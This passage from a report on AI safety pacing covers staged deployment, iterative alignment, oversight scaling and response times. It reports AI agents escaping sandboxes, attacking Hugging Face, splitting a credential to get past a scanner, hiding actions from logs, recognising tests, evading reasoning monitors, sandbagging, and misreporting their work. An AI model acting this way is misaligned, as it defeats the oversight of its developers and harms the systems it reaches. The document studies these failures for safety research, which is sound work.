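The test gave a capable model powerful tools, a reason to misuse them and fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. OpenAI was treating it as a safe way to look for dangers before release, but the test was itself a deployment, and no earlier stage had shown that its risks were tolerable.

The number of agents also mattered, since a small trial could have shown almost none of the activity on the message board. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board, a trial with 100 agents has a 1% chance of producing one, while a run with 30,000 has a 95% chance. Once one agent has started a board, others can join without having the idea themselves. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the board around the attack, more than 90% joined in.

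Difficult tasks and long running times made the behaviour more likely. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part. A short test of solvable tasks would have missed both conditions.

OpenAI did have earlier evidence in its training records. When it reviewed them after the attack, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the computer environment had increased during training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about level, so anyone watching only the total would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind.

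OpenAI was not monitoring these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it estimates that its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened.

The repairs in early July changed the software but not the model. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet access were available. When the tests restarted, its agents found new routes within about a day.

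It is unclear whether the model's abilities had jumped. OpenAI had underestimated the model, but it was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Agents running Sol made up about 5% of those in the attack, and one reproduced a break-in method. About 46 days passed between the clear signs in late May and the attack on 11 July. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows only 1.3x in that time. OpenAI had time to respond, but the people who noticed the early signs and the people who could have stopped the tests did not put the evidence together.

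### A better result with internal users

OpenAI had handled another problem more successfully. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When a limited group of employees used it under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

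In one case, employees told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the task instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to get it past the scanner.

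OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

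This is how staged deployment should work, though two details make the success less reassuring. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen it and used its ideas, so a developer can't always undo what happens at an early stage. OpenAI also rated every action the new monitor missed as low-severity, but one was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

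OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had deliberately left these new safeguards out of the hacking test, so the lessons from internal use gave no protection there.

### Moving the stages inward

One response to the events of July is that developers should begin the stages earlier. Training, testing and internal use would each become a stage, with limits on what the system can access and a decision before it moves to the next stage. Public stages would still be necessary to reveal what customers and attackers do with a model, while the earlier stages would show what the model does with its own tools.

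During training, the developer has to look for misconduct as well as rising scores. OpenAI plans thresholds that will determine whether it contains a model immediately, corrects the problem during training, or corrects it before the next run. It will also reward models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is impossible, which should weaken one of the incentives behind the July attack.

Testing has to start with few agents and short running times, and increase both gradually. The developer also has to assume that the agents will defeat at least one barrier. OpenAI now forbids high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through one tightly controlled service, and puts independent barriers around that work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents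 as agents become more capable.

OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for customers could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the test. That is a large benefit for customers, but leaving these safeguards on could make a dangerous model look safe in a small trial. If they cut the rate of attacks 100-fold, a stage with 100 times as many tasks would produce as many attacks as the small trial would have produced without them. Developers therefore need to test models without safeguards, under much stronger containment.

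Internal use needs someone with the authority to stop it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would probably have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

Every stage also needs reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they examined had disguised some of their actions, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warned that those agents made mistakes and might have misled them.

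During internal stages of deployment, there are no outside users who might notice what the company misses. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues had only part of that access. They could not run the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier events in training and the quality of the company's safeguards.

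Before the first stage, however early it begins, the developer has no observations of the new system and must rely on evidence from weaker models or on an argument, such as a safety case written before training.

### What jump the stages could absorb

Staged deployment can often handle a small jump of up to 4x when the danger comes from users, provided the developer hosts the model itself, widens access gradually and can withdraw it. When the danger comes from the model's own actions, the external release stages start too late. OpenAI's internal safeguards in July failed against a model of about the same scale as one already on sale, so no one could rely on them to handle a jump. OpenAI's new monitoring and containment should do better, but they have not yet been tested against a stronger model.

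After a 100x jump, restricted access would still keep a new skill from most attackers for a time. But early users might not discover how strong the model was, and its containment would have been designed for a much weaker one. A developer could partly test that containment in advance by giving its best existing model 100 times the usual budget and asking it to break out. If the barriers held, that would be some evidence that they could withstand a stronger model, though giving an old model more time is not equivalent to testing a better one.

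Staged deployment would fail after an extreme jump in capability. The system in the first stage could do the work of the people guarding it, so limiting the number of users would no longer limit the harm.

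## Iterative alignment

Staged deployment reveals faults in existing systems. Developers usually use iterative alignment to repair these faults and reduce them in the next system. They search the current model for misbehaviour, such as claiming to have finished work it never did, and train it to stop. The repaired model then helps build its successor by grading answers during training, reading records of the new model's behaviour and running experiments.

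Iterative alignment works only while the overseer, whether a person or an older model, can still judge the work, misbehaviour shows up in tests, and fixes for one generation of models also work on the next. Yudkowsky expects these conditions to fail at the decisive step, regardless of what happened earlier. Researchers have begun to measure how quickly the conditions weaken before that step.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

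People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated that situation at OpenAI by giving a small model the human's part. They fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. Another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct answers, gave the ceiling, the best the student could have done. The measure of success was:

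**share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)**

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. To test whether small steps help, Burns and colleagues also ran a chain with two intermediate sizes, in which each model trained the next larger one.

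| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the gap widened | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | The share held steady or rose | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | Sometimes over 40% for small gaps, near zero for the smallest teachers | The share fell | Clear gain |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | The share stayed about level | None |

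Small steps helped in chess, where teaching got worse as the gap between teacher and student widened. They did not help with predicting people's preferences, where teaching was poor even across small gaps. This task is the closest to real alignment work, because developers train assistants to give answers that a preference predictor rates highly. A developer who avoided every jump in capability would therefore still have poor teaching on this task.

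Students fell short partly because they learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap was wide, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Burns and colleagues therefore changed the training so that a student could keep a confident answer that contradicted its teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-2-level teacher could bring GPT-4, two generations ahead, close to GPT-3.5's performance. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training too long on a weak teacher's labels.

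These results may overstate how well the method works. The student models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of human-level performance on such tasks. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in that writing and might be harder to draw out of a model.

### An overseer with an opponent

The students in those experiments had no reason to mislead their teachers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied overseers whose opponents try to fool them. They had language models play four games against one another in both roles and rated them with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. They measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena score, which is based on users' votes between two models' answers.

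| Game | The overseer's task | As models became more capable | Estimated success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model planted in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
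| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improved, escapers did not | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is close to worthless, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations, since the models spanned only 274 points, from a small open model to the ChatGPT of early 2025.

The estimates already assume the best number of steps. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The formula that Engels and colleagues derive for the chance that every step succeeds then simplifies to:

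**P = (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))^(−n)**

Here *G* is the total gap in general ability and *n* the number of equal steps. *A* is the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
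| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

If the overseer has no advantage, it loses more than half its games at every step, and adding steps makes overall failure more likely. If it has an advantage, smaller steps make each game easier to win but add more chances to fail, so a moderate number of steps works best. As the advantage becomes very large, the best step size approaches about 174 points, a gap at which users would prefer the stronger model about 73% of the time.

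Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of supervision that favour the overseer from the start and in which the overseer gains more from extra intelligence than its opponent does. Under those conditions, the number of supervision steps should rise with the intelligence gap between the two. But in Backdoor Code, where attackers gained faster, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and a single step was best for larger ones.

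The formula also gives the nearest thing to a measurement of how large a jump this method can tolerate. For an overseer with an 800-point advantage, each planned step of 200 points has a 97% chance of success. If one step turns out to be 600 points, its chance of success falls to 76%, and at 1,000 points it falls to 24%. Supervision weakens gradually as jumps get larger, with no threshold at which it suddenly fails. The same overseer can supervise a system 418 points ahead with 90% success, but 99% success requires a gap of no more than about 2 points.

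The risk of losing control also accumulates over ordinary steps. Engels and colleagues propose measuring the half-life of control, the time until the chance of having kept it falls to 50%. If the chance of keeping control is 97% at each generation, that takes about 22 generations, which is five and a half years at one generation a quarter and less than two years at one a month.

These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The games are simple, and the models misbehaved because their instructions told them to. Engels and colleagues tested single steps, then calculated the chains from those results. Elo points also don't convert into effective compute at a fixed rate.

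### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an overseer in a game, which knows it has an opponent, a developer testing its own model does not know whether there is anything to find.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to train models out of scheming, meaning pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they taught the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against covert action. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

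OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains why such a result is ambiguous. The training may have removed the behaviour or taught the models to hide it better, and the two look the same from outside. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. o3 took more covert actions when the researchers removed such thoughts and fewer when they added them.

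Stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of the drop in covert actions. After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of cases. Even if all of those cases would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. The rest came from either real improvement or awareness that the model didn't state.

The rise in models' awareness of being tested is more worrying than its current level. During an OpenAI training run aimed only at capability, stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 2% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in 9.8% of them. If it suspects 95%, they see misbehaviour in only 0.5%, an apparent twentyfold improvement even though the model behaves the same as before in real situations.

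The repairs lasted fairly well. After further capability training, o4-mini's rate of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below its original rate, although the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. On conversations resembling real use, which OpenAI measured differently, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

In an experiment directly relevant to using each model to build the next, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but determined probing could still bring it out. The researchers did not make the model resist the training, as a real schemer might.

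Apollo Research judged in 2025 that models were not yet capable of the most concerning forms of scheming, and noted that they often misjudged a test's purpose. But in July 2026 it reported that the reinforcement learning that companies use in production increases reward-seeking, a tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. In October it reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour. A model that reasons this way could behave well in training to keep its developers from changing it.

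### Losing sight of the reasoning

Researchers found much of this by reading what models wrote while they worked through a problem. That source is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on a test without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Forkast reports that control over written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, within one generation.

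Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies could extend the technique and make models' reasoning completely opaque. Overseers might then lose their best source of evidence because a design changed, even if general ability rose no faster than usual.

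OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. It stayed within its authorised scope more reliably and resisted hidden instructions in web pages better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good evidence that repairs can carry over and improve, but the number of flags could also halve if monitors that rely on written reasoning missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if they caught 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

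A test that counted actions gave the opposite ranking on one kind of behaviour. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of its simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. Both measurements may be correct, since a model can improve across ordinary coding work and get worse at the edge of its abilities, where the stakes are higher.

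### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it in late September. The new model had done worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for and did worse on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

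According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. But it would also continue without asking permission, sometimes using unsafe outside tools. The persistence that makes an agent useful may therefore have undone part of the earlier repair. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was difficult to strike, and the company planned to look for the cause.

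Alignment gains from one version were lost in an update that spanned a few weeks, but tests revealed the loss and the company held back the release.

### Letting AI do the repairs

Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that safety work can keep pace with AI that helps to build itself.

In an experiment reported in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude work on the weak-teacher problem using small open models. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic applied the best method to its larger production model, Claude Sonnet, it found no statistically significant improvement, gentic.news reported. Anthropic also found that the agents cheated in ways it had not anticipated, and concluded that the bottleneck was moving from inventing methods to designing good tests.

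The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave better results on this point. It used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and built on the results for up to 48 hours. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them.

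The best methods reduced all ten faults on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The agents' methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

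Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model align a stronger one, as iterative alignment requires. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch index, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours and with some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the most realistic evidence so far that the cycle can work, but the two-point gap between the models represents only about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

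The agents could improve only what they could measure, and they would have no benchmark for a fault that first appears in a stronger model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict which faults the next one will have. Its forecasts would help when the capability gain resembles those in its training data and would be least reliable after a sudden jump. Chen and colleagues also expect repairs to fall behind capabilities when a fault shows up only in work lasting days, since each attempted repair then takes days to check.

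### How large a jump the cycle can absorb

After a small jump of up to 4x, iterative alignment would probably still work, but less well. The automated researchers' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although that ratio compares numbers of weights and is only a rough guide to effective compute. Some fixes would fail, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that tests before release and accepts delays could redo them. The company would need some tests that the model could not distinguish from real work.

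After a jump of 100x, supervision would still be useful for some tasks, such as answering language questions, but poor for others, such as predicting human preferences. Developers could detect this kind of weakening by checking how often the overseer correctly solves problems with known answers.

The developer would not see the more dangerous failure, in which the stronger model recognises most tests. The model's scores would improve just as the developer lost the ability to judge it, and the developer would take the improvement as permission to continue. The risk of this failure rises with capability, but a single change in training or architecture could also cause it without a jump in capability. A buffer measured in effective compute does not protect against that.

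An extreme jump in capability would end the cycle, because there would be no intermediate model to take over the supervision. Fixes developed on today's assistants would address those assistants' faults, and nobody would have had a chance to study the new system's faults.

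## Decision times against doubling times

A response that takes two months is quick if models improve slowly, and too late if they improve fast enough. To compare a safety measure with the growth it has to keep up with, divide its response time by the doubling time of the capability it watches:

**doublings during the response = response time ÷ doubling time**

The last term of the jump tolerance formula compares decision time with doubling time. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time, since METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and effective compute growing 9x a year doubles every 3.8 months. At that rate, a two-month response allows half a doubling, or 1.4x growth. An eight-month response allows two doublings, or 4x growth, which leaves only 1.5x of the 6x buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

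The ratio of decision time to doubling time can get worse even if people work as fast as ever. At 81x a year, effective compute doubles in just under two months, half the time it takes at 9x a year, so the ratio is twice as large for any given decision time. To respond, people also have to notice a problem, measure it, decide what to do and build the safeguard. If they do these one after another, the times add up.

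### Why calendar intervals fail first

If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 3x in the six months between tests, which is within the 6x buffer. At 81x a year, it grows 9x between tests and exceeds the buffer. Growth of 36x a year would use up the buffer in exactly six months, as would about 22x a year if the tests themselves take another month while training continues.

A testing interval set in effective compute remains adequate at much faster growth than one set in calendar time. A developer that tests after every 4x rise would test about every seven and a half months if effective compute grows 9x a year, and a little under every four months if it grows 81x. If each round of testing takes a month, this schedule stays within a 6x buffer until growth reaches about 130x a year.

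If growth in effective compute triggers the tests, testers have half as long between rounds when progress doubles in speed. They also have to know when effective compute has risen 4x, and developers can't measure post-training's contribution well. A sensible rule is to test after a 4x rise or on a set date, whichever comes first. Faster growth then shortens the interval between tests, but not the time people need to run them and act on the results.

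### A laboratory trial that its subject outran

Some questions about the dangers of AI take most of a year to answer, such as whether a model helps a beginner do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Written tests measure what the model knows, but not what a beginner can do with its advice in the lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received safety training and a short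 course in using AI, but no protocols or help at the bench.

The five tasks used a harmless laboratory virus to model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. But the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and both groups rated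 YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range is wide because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Actual success rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

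The models changed during the trial, with GPT-5 arriving on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after that session. By then the best score on the Epoch index had risen from 150.0 to 156.2. The results came 237 days after the first session, or nearly two doubling times.

So the upper limit of 2.6x describes models that were no longer the best when the figure came out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer models built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was the weak point of the 2025 models. The success rate without AI will stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on which model is newest, and later trials can reuse the tasks and scoring.

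### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI responded much faster when its own models approached a hacking threshold. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a stated goal.

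On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. The evidence came from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

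By then OpenAI was already repairing its research systems after the Hugging Face attack. That work included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. Two days later OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

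Release came 27 days after the first warning, less than a quarter of a doubling time. OpenAI saved most of a month by acting on a danger it could not rule out instead of waiting for proof. It could also build on existing safeguards, having strengthened its cyber protections with every launch since February. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and access limits.

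OpenAI had to pause some work on Astra because it lacked the stricter controls, so that work had already involved a model that turned out to be Critical. This is overshoot by the report's definition, and the 27 days began after the model had crossed the threshold. Astra was also harder to measure than the quick verdict suggests. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 severe flaws that had become public more recently.

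Another pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and they found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that the company expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

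The August repairs were therefore incomplete. Only about three weeks passed between the restart of the large run and the September escape. If the response to the July attack ended only when training resumed in October, it took 73 days, still well under one doubling time. OpenAI's trouble in the summer therefore came more from gaps in its first repairs than from capabilities growing faster than it could respond. In October METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

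### Response times side by side

Companies also set standing deadlines. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full capability assessment. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. The table compares these deadlines with actual delays.

| Response | Time | Growth if effective compute doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
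|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for the most severe monitoring alerts | About an hour | None to speak of | None to speak of |
| OpenAI's September pause, to repair its research systems | 11 days | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| OpenAI, from first warning about Astra to release with new safeguards | 27 days | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Full capability assessment, Anthropic's 2025 policy | About a month | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Outside review of an Anthropic Risk Report | 30 days | 1.2x | 1.4x |
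| Anthropic's delay to improve security and alignment before its next training run | At least six weeks | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| METR's study of Anthropic's internal data | About 11 weeks | 1.6x | 2.4x |
| Interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | 1.7x to 2.8x | 2.8x to 8x |
| Biology trial, first session to publication | 237 days | 3.9x | 15x |

At the four-month pace, only the biology trial and the longer gaps between Risk Reports last a full doubling. But the delays add up when responses run in sequence. Unless a model triggers a quicker analysis, up to seven months can pass between its first internal use at Anthropic and the Risk Report that covers it, and outside reviewers need about another month to comment. Over those eight months, capability would rise 4x at the four-month pace and 16x at the two-month pace. Anthropic says it will try to finish outside reviews before its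 board sees the report, which would remove one step from the sequence. It requires an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

### Ways to respond sooner

Automation shortens the first part of a response, which is noticing the problem. OpenAI designed the monitors described earlier to trigger a pause within an hour of a severe problem, unless staff can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing monitored. A developer that monitored everything on a fixed budget would lose about a quarter of a doubling, or a month of progress at the four-month pace. That loss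 would occur only once, while faster progress makes the time saved more valuable each year. Automated tests, by contrast, stop helping once models get perfect scores on them.

A second approach is to build the safeguard before anyone needs it. OpenAI did this in biology, where it set out stronger protections in June 2025 as its models approached the High level. Anthropic is doing something similar by delaying its next training run until January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use half of a three-month lead.

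Outsiders can't easily verify such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. The post accepts that the company probably moved something, because its share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk.

Early safeguards also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. And a company can build safeguards in advance only for dangers it has thought of.

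Forecasts could let developers start the work even earlier. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and a forecast puts the dangerous level two doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the developer has eight months and finishes two months early. If doublings speed up to two months each, it has four months and finishes two months late, even though the forecast was right about the threshold and wrong only about the pace.

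Forecasters can also overestimate risk. Before the biology trial, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. A safeguard triggered by that forecast would have taken effect early and inconvenienced some honest researchers. That harm is minor compared with OpenAI's error in July, when it underestimated its model and left the test unmonitored.

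#### Delays that stay

AI can help with much of this work, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If safety work speeds up as much as capabilities do, the ratio of decision time to doubling time stays the same. In the biology trial, 180 of the 237 days came after the last session. If analysis and publication had taken only a month, the trial would have lasted about three months, and effective compute would have risen 1.6x in that time instead of 3.9x. But some delays won't speed up, such as the eight weeks at the bench, because people learn and cells grow at their own pace. Eight weeks is about half a doubling time now and would be nearly two if effective compute doubled every month.

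Other people's software is also slow to change, though legislatures are slower still. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many systems use. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February, before anyone knew the bug was a security problem. No new version had come out, so ordinary users went unprotected for months. A developer that finds such a flaw with a new model can patch its own systems in days, but attackers with a similar model can use the flaw against everyone who hasn't updated.

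### How much time a jump leaves

Suppose a model is at the alarm level of a 6x buffer when a small jump of 4x arrives, and a test detects it at once. The model is then 1.5x short of danger. If capability doubles every four months, people have about ten weeks to respond. That is enough time for OpenAI's response to Astra, or for a month's assessment followed by 27 days of building, but a study as long as METR's would finish about a week late. If capability doubles every two months, people have only five weeks. A month's assessment would fit but would leave almost no time to act on it, and safeguards that took six weeks to build, the length of Anthropic's delay, would arrive about a week late. Pausing training would give the developer more time.

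After a 100x jump from the same starting point, the model is about 17x past the dangerous level before anyone begins to respond. Faster assessments and reviews then only shorten the time people are exposed. Response times should then be compared with how fast the system can do harm rather than with the doubling time. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to take over much of Hugging Face's systems in July, so monitors that lead to a pause within an hour could interrupt an attack at that speed, provided they recognise it. A much stronger model might be faster or harder to read.

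An extreme jump leaves no useful time to respond, because the system could already do the work of the people responding to it. Only safeguards already running when the jump happened could help.

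## Lawmaking and revision cycles

A company can change its safety policy as soon as a few executives agree. A legislature has to draft a bill, negotiate it, pass it and give companies time to comply, and it may have to repeat the process to correct a mistake. The laws that now cover the most capable AI models took between eight months and more than five years to go from first text to enforceable duties. At four months per doubling, that is two to sixteen doublings.

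### The pacing problem

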